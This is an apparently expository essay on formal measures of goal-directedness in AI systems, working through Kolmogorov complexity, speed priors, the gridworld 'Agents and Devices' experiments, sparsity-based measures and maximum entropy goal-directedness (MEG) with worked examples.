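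By the inequality, the difference K(π) − K(U) − K(E) can't exceed c, but it can be hugely negative, as when someone proposes an elaborate utility function for a robot that always moves up. Calling a policy goal-directed when the difference comes close to c would be unreliable, because c is little more than the length of the planner in the chosen language. On a machine with a one-bit instruction for planning, no policy would score above a few bits. No positive score the measure can give is larger than the uncertainty that the invariance theorem allows.

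Orseau and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of probability. The Solomonoff prior gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs are more probable. If the devices in their comparison are all possible programs weighted this way, describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most the length of one interpreter.

Another drawback of K is that no program can compute it. A short program that outputs an object proves that the object is simple, but proving that it is complex requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. For any fixed set of axioms, there is even a limit that no proof can show a particular string's complexity to exceed. A finding of goal-directedness needs this kind of proof, because it depends on the direct description being long.

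Vanessa Kosoy's measure avoids the problem posed by the inequality by comparing U with every policy that scores at least as high on U as π does, instead of with π alone. Other fixes change how the lengths are counted.

### Charging for computation time

A direct description that contains a planner has to run the planner to produce the behaviour. We can count this computation by adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, so a 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps has a total of about 1,020 bits. With the logarithm, storing n bits adds about as much to the total as finding them by trial and error, which takes around 2^n attempts.

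Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is a probability distribution built on this idea. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that it gives a program of length l that runs for t steps a weight of roughly 2^(−2l)/t, and proposes a variant with weight 2^(−l)/t. Under the variant, the strings that no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

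If planning time adds to the length of direct descriptions but not goal-based ones, the most that a goal can save rises from c to about c plus the logarithm of the planning time. A planner that tries every sequence of 100 moves, with four options each time, goes through 4^100 = 2^200 sequences, which adds 200 bits. But there is usually a faster method. On the 100 by 100 grid, a search that spreads outwards from the goal reaches each square once and might take 100,000 steps, which adds only 17 bits. A robot that goes straight to its goal through an easy maze therefore scores hardly any better than before. The added term mostly measures how hard the planning problem is, rather than whether the system has a goal.

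The number of bits added for running time also depends on the machine. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown. If the slowdown squares the running time, 2^200 steps become 2^400, and the added bits double from 200 to 400. The invariance theorem's additive constant doesn't bound such an increase.

Orseau and colleagues also noticed that if agents' planning time isn't penalised, anyone can reduce the penalty on a slow device by describing it as an agent. This uses Shah's trick again, with a utility function that runs the device's program and gives 1 to whatever it outputs. They suggest counting the utility function's length l twice, so that its weight is 2^(−2l) instead of 2^(−l). The effect of this change depends on which speed prior the devices have. Suppose a device's program has 1,000 bits and runs for about a billion steps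 (2^30), and that rewriting it as a utility function adds 20 bits.

| Charge for devices | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Cost as an agent, utility function charged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length plus log of time (the variant) | 1,030 | 1,020 | 2,040 |
| Twice the length plus log of time (Schmidhuber) | 2,030 | 1,020 | 2,040 |

Without the double charge, this goalless program counts as an agent under both priors. With it, the program correctly counts as a device, but under Schmidhuber's prior the margin is only 10 bits and would vanish if the program ran a thousand times longer. Under the variant, the correction is much too large. An agent with a 5,000-bit utility function would be measured at 10,000 bits, whereas a device containing the same function and a 1,000-bit planner would be measured at little more than 6,000. Anything with complicated goals, which presumably includes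 people, would therefore count as a device.

Penalising programs for running time sacrifices little predictive power. Filan and colleagues prove that, on a deterministic sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, the errors of a predictor based on their variant grow only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Unlike K, the speed priors are computable, but they are impractical because, in general, Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and the variant doubly exponential time. Orseau and colleagues used neither in their experiments.

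### Restricting the direct descriptions

Instead, they restricted devices to lookup tables. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device looks up its move in a table with one entry for each combination of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell make 24 entries, so a fixed rule takes 48 bits. No such table can contain a planner, so the inequality no longer applies.

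The comparison then gives sensible answers. When the triangle turned at each wall it met, its moves took 20.1 nats to encode as a device's and 45.6 as an agent's. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they took 18.2 nats as a device's and 11.3 as an agent's. The agent encoding is about 10 bits shorter in the second case, a difference far smaller than the length of most planners. If the set of devices had included one that headed for the balloons by the same rules as the agents, the difference would have been about 1 bit with half the prior weight on that device, and about 9 bits with a thousandth. The result therefore depends on excluding such devices or giving them little weight.

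There is a reasonable case for keeping them out. By "device" people usually mean something that reacts, and the restricted test checks whether reactions alone explain the behaviour. Keeping them out also makes the direct lengths computable. But every result is then relative to a class of devices that somebody chose. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the prior could even depend on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such dependence that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right about this version of the test, although anyone can still check the claim that no table of this kind predicts the triangle as well as a goal does.

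It is harder to decide in what respect the devices should be weak. In the experiments, the device's input is its last move and one cell, while the agent's planner uses the triangle's row and column and a full map. Part of the agent's advantage may therefore come from better information. Giving the device a table with an entry for every square wouldn't help much. On a path that never crosses itself, each step uses an entry for the first time, so encoding the move takes the full 2 bits because nothing earlier in the path helps predict it.

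Leaving out an input can also make a simple mechanism look like an agent. An insect that always turns towards the brighter side follows a one-line rule, but a table without brightness among its inputs can't express that rule, so "it wants to reach the lamp" becomes the shortest description available. One safeguard would be to repeat the test against classes of devices with progressively longer memories and more inputs, and report how much memory and how many inputs the devices need before their descriptions are as short as the goal-based one.

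### Counting rewards instead of bits

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid the reference machine by using a utility function's sparsity instead of its length. A reward function is sparse if it gives rewards at only a few states, or for only a few transitions between states. Sparsity stands in for simplicity because a few rewards need a shorter description than a reward for every state. It is much easier to work with than program length, since counting non-zero rewards doesn't involve a search through programs. Xu and Rivera use it to generate policies for training a classifier.

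The number of rewards distinguishes the two standard cases on the 100-square grid. The robot that heads for one square needs a single reward, at that square. Shah's function needs 99 rewards, one for the chosen move from each square other than the goal.

But a sparser reward can easily have a longer description. On the small grid, "every square in row 4" takes 3.3 bits to specify and puts rewards at ten squares, while "row 4, column 7" takes 6.6 bits and puts a reward at one. Adding a condition to a goal makes the description longer and the reward sparser, so a sparsity measure counts the more complicated goal as simpler. This matters for an objection from Rajcic and Søgaard, who ask how any measure, including one based on sparsity, can distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. Sparsity favours the narrower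 goal even without evidence from the player's behaviour. Program length gives at least a rough answer, because the extra condition has to save more bits in predicting the player than it takes to state.

Sparsity also depends on how someone divides the world into states. If each state includes one of 50 battery levels, a reward for being at the goal square covers 50 states instead of one. Conversely, if the state includes a marker that stays on as long as the twitching robot follows its list of twitches, a single reward for finishing with the marker on specifies the whole list. The list is then part of the environment's description instead of the utility function, and sparsity doesn't measure its length there. Sparsity is a workable substitute for choosing a language when the environment has an obvious set of states that nobody designed around the policy. Otherwise, someone has to choose the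 states, and that choice is just as open as the choice of language.

### How far a badly chosen machine can distort a measure

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of machine can distort a related measure, Legg–Hutter intelligence. This is the average reward that a policy earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. It lies between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is defined as the policy with the highest average.

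Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after it does anything else, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it dominates AIXI's weighted average over environments. AIXI's expected reward for any other action is then below some tiny number ε, because that action almost certainly leads to hell. As long as AIXI expects more than ε from doing nothing, it does nothing. It also never collects evidence against hell, since the hellish environment and the normal one look identical until it acts.

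AIXI built on a suitable machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence when measured on the original machine. If we instead keep AIXI fixed and change the machine used for the measure, AIXI can score below ε while another policy scores above 1 − ε. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores within ε of the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to the best actions.

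Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. On a deterministic sequence, the number of errors a Solomonoff predictor makes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors before the data correct the predictor. An agent gets no such correction about actions it never takes, because it doesn't observe their results.

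A measure of goal-directedness that subtracts one complexity from another is also less sensitive to the choice of machine than Legg–Hutter intelligence. Changing the machine can multiply an environment's weight by 2^c, or about a thousand when c = 10, which can greatly change an average that lies between 0 and 1. The same change shifts a difference between complexities by only a few times c. A machine can cancel a saving of ten thousand bits only if its interpreters are thousands of bits long.

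The construction with hell does carry over to the agent's beliefs. The robot believes that every direction but one leads to a trapdoor, and the machine is rigged so that this belief takes almost no bits to describe. If the direct description is a table of 198 bits and the goal-based description is a program on the rigged machine, any computable policy someone picks in advance will seem strongly goal-directed. If both descriptions are programs on the rigged machine, the goal-based one loses this false advantage, because a short program can read the policy off the belief. So restricting direct descriptions to tables restores the gap but also makes the test easier to rig.

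### The search for a natural machine

One could try to exclude rigged machines by requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter list the lengths of these interpreters. With ε at one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the favoured policy, so the requirement excludes machines rigged for complicated policies. A machine rigged for "do nothing" would still pass, because that policy is so short. Leike and Hutter also object that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

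Müller tried to do without a standard. Unnatural machines are hard to imitate, as the million coin tosses show, so he considered a random walk in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, natural machines would come up often and unnatural ones rarely, and the frequencies could serve as weights. He proved that it doesn't settle, because there are endless chains of machines in which each one almost always turns into the next, and the walk can follow such a chain and never return.

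Some restricted sets of machines have stable frequencies, but relabelling the outputs of every machine in such a set gives another set that is just as good. Müller argues that any attempt to remove the constant will fail for this reason, since objects have no inherent names. On the grid, one person might number the squares row by row and another in a scrambled order. Both numberings identify every square, but with the scrambled one, even finding the square above takes a long program.

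Testers can still agree on a range of languages rather than one. If the planner takes between 300 and 1,000 bits in all of them, the goal-based description is shorter than the table of moves on every open grid of 31 by 31 or larger, and longer on every grid of 16 by 16 or smaller. The result depends on the language only for sizes in between.

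## Comparing goal-based and direct descriptions of recorded behaviour

An observer often has only a record of what a system did, not its whole policy. Orseau and colleagues take such a record and compute how probable it is under a collection of direct descriptions and under a collection of goals, rather than looking for the shortest program that reproduces it. These two probabilities can be converted into description lengths.

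The record lists the system's input (what it senses) and output (what it does) at each time step. Both kinds of description predict only the outputs and take the inputs as given, so neither has to explain the surroundings. In the paper's experiments, the system is the triangle on the grid with balloons. An experimenter chooses all the triangle's moves, then runs the calculation on the resulting route.

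### From a record to two probabilities

A mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of many models. The observer does not have to pick the right model in advance, because the models that predict the record well gain most of the weight.

The direct mixture has a small predictor for each of the 24 contexts in the device's lookup table (a last move and the kind of cell ahead). Suppose the triangle has been in a context n times and moved left on k of those occasions. The next time it is there, the predictor gives a left move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4). On the first visit, every move therefore has a probability of 1/4. This rule comes from averaging, with equal weights, over all the ways of dividing probability among four moves. For all n visits to one context together, the probability is

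3! × u! × d! × l! × r! / (n + 3)!

where u, d, l and r count the moves up, down, left and right in that context, and 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Multiplying the results for all contexts gives the probability of the whole record. A context that never comes up contributes a factor of 1, so the description spends bits only on situations the triangle met.

The goal mixture takes more work. For each balloon, a standard planning algorithm uses the map to find the best moves from every square, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 otherwise. Later rewards count for less, so the shortest route is best. The simulated agent makes mistakes at a constant rate ε, and the best moves share the remaining probability, 1 − ε.

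Nobody knows ε in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If m of the T moves in the record were best moves, and each step had one best move, the average has a closed form:

1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, m) × 3^(T − m))

Here C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T, and the last factor appears because each mistake could have been any of three moves. For the system that picked the best of four actions 90 times out of 100, this comes to 66.5 bits. Using the best error rate, chosen in hindsight, would reduce this by less than 4 bits.

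The last steps are to average over the four balloons with equal weights and apply Bayes' rule. If the direct and goal mixtures start out equally likely and assign the record probabilities D and G respectively, the probability that the system is an agent is G/(G + D).

### Why the odds are a difference in code length

For a receiver to know where each message ends, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords can't exceed 1, so shortening one record's codeword means lengthening others. Probabilities also add up to at most 1, and the best code for a given set of probabilities therefore gives a record of probability p a codeword of about −log2(p) bits. Practical methods come within a couple of bits of this for a whole record.

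Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the goal mixture, the map and the list of inputs. The sender can then transmit the triangle's moves in −log2(G) bits. With the direct mixture, it would take −log2(D) bits. The goal mixture therefore saves log2(G/D) bits, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of a goal. Each bit saved doubles those odds, and each nat multiplies them by about 2.7.

A utility function's weight in the mixture determines its description length. With four equally likely balloons, each has a weight of 1/4, which adds 2 bits to the description. A longer list of goals gives each goal a smaller weight and so a longer description. In principle the list could contain every computable reward function, with shorter ones weighted more heavily, but the experiments use only the four balloons.

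### Ten steps along a corridor

If the triangle moves right ten times in a corridor, with an empty cell in front of it each time, only one context occurs, in which the last move was right and the cell ahead is empty. The direct mixture gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. The product is 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286.

Suppose one balloon lies straight ahead, so that moving right is the only best move at every step. Averaged over error rates, an agent that wants this balloon makes the ten moves with probability 1/11. This goal has a weight of 1/4 in the mixture, and the other three goals make the moves so unlikely that they add almost nothing. The mixture therefore gives the moves a probability of about 1/44. The odds are 286/44, or 6.5 to 1, in favour of a goal, and the goal-based description is 2.7 bits shorter.

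If there are a hundred possible goals instead of four, and still only one fits, the goal mixture gives the triangle's same moves a probability of about 1/1100. The odds are then 3.8 to 1 against a goal. For a walk of n steps and a list of N goals, the odds in favour of a goal are (n + 2)(n + 3)/(6N), so a longer walk can offset a longer list.

| Steps in the corridor | Direct mixture | Odds with four goals | Odds with a hundred goals |
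|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/56 | 2.3 to 1 for a goal | 10.7 to 1 against |
| 10 | 1/286 | 6.5 to 1 for a goal | 3.8 to 1 against |
| 22 | 1/2,300 | 25 to 1 for a goal | even |
| 50 | 1/23,426 | 115 to 1 for a goal | 4.6 to 1 for a goal |

The number of goals matters less if many of them predict the same moves. When four of the hundred goals lie further along the same corridor, all four fit the walk perfectly and their weights add up. The goal mixture then gives 4/1100, or 1/275, which is again slightly more than the direct mixture gives. The result therefore depends on the share of listed goals that fit the behaviour. On a grid where every square is a possible goal, the observer can conclude that the triangle is heading somewhere to the right well before knowing which square is its goal.

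A mistake weakens the case for a goal. If the triangle turns back on the last of its ten steps, the direct mixture gives the path a probability of 1/2860, and the goal mixture, with four goals, gives it 1/1320. The odds in favour of a goal drop from 6.5 to 2.2.

### A reaction that loses to a goal

The rule "if the cell ahead is empty, keep going right" completely describes the walk along the corridor without mentioning a goal. It seems no longer than "go to the balloon", yet the odds in favour of a goal keep growing with every step.

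This is because the two mixtures handle noise differently. In the goal mixture, the goal determines the best move, and only the error rate has to be estimated. In the direct mixture, separate probabilities have to be estimated for all four moves, and little prior weight goes to the triangle always making the same one. We could instead treat the direct description like the goal-based one, as a fixed rule with an unknown error rate. The rule picks one of four moves, each with weight 1/4, and averaging over error rates gives 1/11 as before. The direct description then also has a probability of 1/44, so the odds are even. The whole advantage of 6.5 to 1 in this example therefore comes from the model of noise.

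The same choice affects longer records. If the triangle circles round four squares for 25 steps, the direct mixture takes about 18 nats to encode the moves, whereas four fixed rules with a shared error rate would take 8.8. The saving of roughly 9 nats exceeds some of the margins in the paper's results. It isn't always available, because a triangle that sometimes turns and sometimes goes straight on in the same context doesn't follow a fixed rule. But anyone applying the method should give both descriptions the same kind of error, because otherwise the comparison partly measures which one learns faster.

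### Six routes on the grid

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along six routes and encoded each route with both a goal-based and a direct description. Lengths are in nats, and the shorter description is preferred.

| Route | Direct | Goal-based | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 26.09 | 43.33 | Device |
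| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The paper's figures contain two discrepancies, neither of which changes a result. For the wall-following route, one copy gives 20.09 and 45.55 nats, while another gives 26.09 and 43.33. Both state that the direct description is shorter by 17.24 nats, which matches only the second pair. The smaller discrepancy is in the circles, where the paper gives 18.01 nats. The formula gives 18.08, because a loop of four squares has four contexts, and over 25 steps three of them occur six times and one occurs seven times. The value 18.08 also fits the paper's stated gap of 19.40.

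The wall-following device could be described as a triangle that wants to avoid walls, and Orseau and colleagues admit that it looks more like an agent than a triangle running in circles does. It no longer looks like one once the rule is stated as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The experiment doesn't test wall avoidance as a goal, because it isn't on the list. The 43.33 nats measure how badly the desire for a balloon explains wall-following. A desire to avoid walls would probably also predict the route poorly, because in open space nearly every move would satisfy it equally well.

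The triangle's route to the magenta balloon contains no mistakes and gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. Its clumsy route to the blue balloon gives higher odds, nearly 100,000 to 1. That route took 66 steps, when the shortest would have taken 36. On a grid, every step away from the target takes another step to undo, so the triangle took 51 steps towards the balloon and 15 away from it, assuming it never bumped into a wall. Describing all 66 moves as random guesses would take 91.5 nats. The 15 mistakes make the goal-based description much longer, but it still saves 19.5 nats, while the direct description saves only 8. Orseau and colleagues explain the result by the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, since few routes without a goal would have ended there.

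The clumsier triangle therefore gets the higher odds. The odds measure how strongly the record supports having a goal at all, not how well the system pursues it, so a long record can give overwhelming support for a goal even if the system pursues it badly. The inferred error rate is a better measure of competence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well a model pursues a goal by comparing its performance with what it could achieve if it used its capabilities fully. It doesn't compare goal-based descriptions with direct ones.

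### When neither description fits

For the random moves, the paper lists how often the triangle made each move in each context. Putting these counts, which cover 99 moves, into the formula for the direct mixture reproduces the figure of 141.64 nats. Guessing uniformly among the four possible moves takes only 137.2 nats. Both the direct and the goal-based descriptions are therefore worse than guessing, because each uses extra nats to allow for regularities that the random moves don't have.

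The triangle nevertheless gets a 92% probability of being a device. Bayes' rule divides the probability between only two hypotheses here, so a bad description can easily win against a slightly worse one. If pure randomness were a third hypothesis with an equal prior, it would beat the direct mixture by about 80 to 1. Reporting the number of nats that guessing takes next to the other two figures would reveal such cases. For the circles, guessing takes 34.7 nats, less than the 37.48 nats of the goal-based description, so the balloons do not help explain that route.

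Adding a goal to the list can also make random behaviour look goal-directed. If an agent values every outcome equally, all its moves tie for best, so each has a probability of 1/4 and the agent predicts random behaviour as well as guessing does. Adding this indifference to the four balloons as a fifth goal would shorten the goal-based description of the random moves to about 138.9 nats. The result would flip to odds of about 16 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to exclude indifference or treat it as the absence of a goal.

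### Changing goals on the way

People often switch goals halfway, and a model that allows only one goal per record handles this badly. On the fifth route, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching it. Whichever balloon the model assumes is the goal, much of the route looks like a string of mistakes. With a single goal, the goal-based description takes 92.14 nats and the direct one takes 64.49, so the triangle counts as a device.

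Orseau and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a technique from data compression called the switching prior. It is a mixture over all possible sequences of goals. After step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1), and with probability 1/(t + 1) it draws a goal afresh from the list. Changes of goal are therefore fairly likely early on and rarer later. The calculation doesn't have to go through the sequences one by one, because it keeps a single weight for each goal and updates it at every step:

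new weight = t/(t + 1) × (old weight × p / P) + (starting weight)/(t + 1)

Here p is the probability of the triangle's latest move under the goal, and P is the average of p over all goals, using their old weights. The first term is the usual Bayesian update. The second returns a little weight to every goal, so a goal that has long predicted badly can regain weight quickly when it starts to predict well.

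If the agent never changes its goal, the factors t/(t + 1) multiply to 1/(T + 1) over T steps, so allowing for changes adds at most ln(T + 1) nats, or 4.6 nats for a hundred steps. A change after step t adds about ln(t + 1) nats for the timing and ln(4) for the choice of balloon, which comes to 4.4 nats after step 20.

The switching prior shortens the goal-based description of the fifth route from 92.14 nats to 30.30, so the triangle counts as an agent by a wide margin. The weights also show when the evidence arrives. After the turn, they remain spread over several balloons, and they settle on the green one only after the triangle enters the middle corridor.

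A description that assigns an agent a new goal at every step can fit any behaviour, but it is longer than a direct description, because stating a single move directly takes 1.4 nats and a change of goal always takes more. A change after step 20 shortens the description only if the new goal then predicts at least four moves almost perfectly. A triangle that twitches at random produces such a predictable run only by luck.

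The technique doesn't combine with the closed form for the error rate, so the calculation tries 50 fixed rates between 0 and 1 instead, which takes 50 times as much computation. Orseau and colleagues warn that the approximation may deteriorate after a few hundred steps. They apply the technique only to this route, since it would have made little difference on the others, and only to the agents. Because the devices aren't also allowed to change from one table of reactions to another, some of the agent's 34-nat advantage may reflect the freedom to change rather than the presence of a goal.

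### Limits of the experiment

All six results match how most people would describe the routes, but the experiment's design made agreement likely. The experimenter drew each route to illustrate a type of behaviour and chose the list of goals beforehand, always including the triangle's real destinations. A triangle heading for an unmarked corner would have had no matching goal and could have been classified as a device. The results show that the formulas can separate clear cases, but not how often they would succeed on systems whose nature isn't known in advance.

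The agents also have the correct map. The paper's general theory lets an agent start out uncertain about its environment and learn by Bayes' rule, but the experiments don't use this. A triangle that took a detour because it wrongly believed a corridor was blocked would lose points for every step of the detour, just as if it had moved at random.

Orseau and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the routes, though they say that a comparison with human judgement would be informative. Such a comparison would also test the thermostat-like cases, where a small difference in nats determines whether a system is classified as an agent or a device, and where people might well disagree with each other.

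Allowing arbitrary beliefs as well as arbitrary goals would bring the vacuity objection back. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system by a single object that contains both the system's beliefs about its environment and what counts as success there. They prove that for every deterministic policy, some such object makes that policy the only optimal one. The proof relies on beliefs like the one about the trapdoors, under which any departure from the actual behaviour means failure.

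McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem in a sense, and name the approach of *Agents and Devices* as one that has to overcome it. Since a perfect fit always exists, the comparison depends on how much weight the mixture gives to each combination of goal and beliefs. With four balloons and a fixed map, the contrived combinations have no weight, so the problem doesn't arise. In a richer setting, someone has to assign the weights, and McGregor and colleagues don't offer a rule for doing so. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what a real system can compute or remember.

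### Later uses

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) came closest to running a second test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they use the method to define when a trained system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. They enlarged the grid to 20 by 20 squares and counted every accessible square as a possible goal, up to 400 instead of four. They left out the switching prior. They also described devices as tables of fixed reactions with an unknown error rate, which makes the comparison between devices and agents more equal than in the original experiment.

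The longer list didn't change the result in the clear cases. For shortest paths to a fixed square, the direct description took 20.8 nats and the goal-based one 5.7. Naming one of 400 squares would alone take 6 nats, so many possible goal squares must have predicted the same moves and together shortened the description, as in the corridor. A second kind of path started at a random square and wandered for 50 steps, unless it crossed a memorised route that it could follow to the end. For these paths, the direct description took 69 nats and the goal-based one 72, and the probability of an agent was about 7%. Fifty random moves take 69.3 nats, so the direct description saved almost nothing, and "device" again meant little more than "not an agent".

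Scripts, not trained networks, produced these paths. Orseau ran the calculation himself, so it extends the original experiment but doesn't independently replicate it, and no independent replication seems to exist. Langosco and colleagues also say that larger tests are difficult because a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow. They add that some systems, such as a group of agents, don't fit naturally into a division between agents and devices.

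Xu and Rivera likewise object that the original method was tried only in small gridworlds. Their own measure is also a ratio of two probabilities, but it applies to a whole policy. In one version, the numerator is the probability of drawing the policy by picking a random reward function and then an optimal policy for it, and the denominator is the probability of drawing it from all policies at random. Using random policies instead of devices makes the ratio easier to estimate with a trained classifier. But it also removes the most useful competing explanation, because a simple reaction such as turning at walls has no special weight among random policies. The ratio therefore can't show that such a reaction explains the behaviour better than a goal does. Xu and Rivera find the original treatment of devices more elegant.

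*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) names *Agents and Devices* as the most closely related earlier work. It measures the extent to which a system can be seen as pursuing a goal, instead of choosing between two classes, and replaces the constant error rate with a model of behaviour derived from the principle of maximum entropy.

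## Measuring how well a utility function predicts a policy

Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt presented *Measuring Goal-Directedness* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a candidate utility function predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. The predictions are based on the assumption that the system pursues the utility function with some degree of competence, and MEG uses the degree that predicts best.

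The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves once, left or right. It scores 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes to the cheese in 80% of episodes.

### The most random way to succeed

Predicting this mouse requires a policy for an agent that wants cheese but sometimes misses it. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. They measure randomness by entropy, the average code length of the policy's choices.

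The mouse earns 0.6 points on average (0.8 − 0.2). The most random way to earn 0.6 is to be equally reliable whichever end the cheese is at. A mouse that found the cheese every time it was on the right and 60% of the time it was on the left would earn the same average. But wanting cheese would not explain that mouse's preference for the right, so the predictor leaves the preference out.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the choice of the most random policy as a game in which an opponent picks the true probabilities from all those consistent with what the predictor knows. Choosing the most random policy minimises the predictor's worst-case code length. They also explain why the entropy should cover only the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them. If the entropy included the randomness of outcomes, the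 predictor would expect a robot on ice to seek out slippery squares just because the outcomes there are uncertain.

The calculations apply to Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action. In these environments, each level of success has exactly one most random policy, a version of Boltzmann rationality, so a single number β covers all levels of competence. At β = 0 the predicted behaviour is random, and as β grows it becomes closer to optimal. When β is negative, the agent is predicted to avoid what the utility function rewards, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese can score as high as one that seeks it.

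### The formula and the mouse

MEG is the largest value, over all β, of

average over episodes of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/N)]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. At each step, a is the action the system took in state s, π_β(a | s) is the probability the predictor assigned to that action, and N is the number of actions available. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

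For the mouse, the best β is ln 2, or 0.69. The predictor then weights the two moves by e^0.69 = 2 and e^−0.69 = 1/2, which is four to one in favour of the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the predictor gives each of its moves a probability of 1, and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The score rises more slowly than success. The 80% mouse gets 60% of the perfect mouse's utility but only 28% of its score.

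In general, MEG lies between 0 and the sum of ln N over all the decisions. A policy that picks actions at random scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum.

Multiplying the utility function by a constant makes no difference, because β adjusts to compensate. Earlier methods in inverse reinforcement learning often fixed β at 1 in the Boltzmann formula. With β fixed, rescaling the utility function changes how well it predicts the same behaviour. Doubling all the rewards improves the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, but lowers it for the 80% mouse from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

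A policy also scores 0 for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. This seems right, since a score of 0 means the supposed goal predicts nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a corridor without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, so every agent would count as pursuing whatever it cannot influence. They acknowledge that MEG gives all such agents 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours remain equally goal-directed. In their other example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is again 0, provided the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, not on how soon.

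### Finding the best predictor

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of a move depends on what the agent will do next, and an imperfect agent won't always do the best thing. Soft value iteration allows for this by working backwards from the last step. At that step, the value Q of an action is the utility it earns on average. At earlier steps,

Q(s, a) = average of [utility now + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′))]

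where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The predictor then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)).

The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum. When β is large, it is close to the value of the best next action, plus a small bonus if several actions are nearly as good. Suppose two moves lead to equally good rewards, but the first leaves four ways to collect the reward and the second leaves one. At high β, the predictor makes the first move four times as likely as the second, because the most random policy that still succeeds uses all five routes equally often.

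To find the best β, the algorithm starts from a guess, computes the predictor's policy, and subtracts the utility that policy earns from the utility the observed policy earns. The difference equals the slope of the predictor's accuracy as β changes, so the algorithm raises β when the difference is positive and lowers it when the difference is negative. The accuracy has a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower one.

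For the 80% mouse, the predictor earns 0 at the starting value of β = 0, while the mouse earns 0.6. With a step size of 1, β moves to 0.6, where the predictor gets the cheese 77% of the time. The next two steps take β to 0.66 and 0.68, and it settles at 0.69. For the perfect mouse, β rises forever because the predictor always earns less than the mouse, but the score still converges. At β = 3 the score is 0.691, and its limit is 0.693.

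If no candidate utility function is available, the algorithm must also search for one. MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network that assigns a number to each state. At every step, they adjust the network to raise the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than the predictor does, and to lower the utility of states it visits less often. The search can stop at a local maximum of predictive accuracy, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score, and the bound is approximate if sampling replaces the exact calculation. A low score may mean that the system pursues no goal or that the search failed to find the goal it pursues.

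### When a utility function pays for itself

MEG measures a saving in code length. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes a two-part code with total length L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the length of the data D when encoded with the help of H. MEG is the average saving in L(D|H) per episode, compared with guessing.

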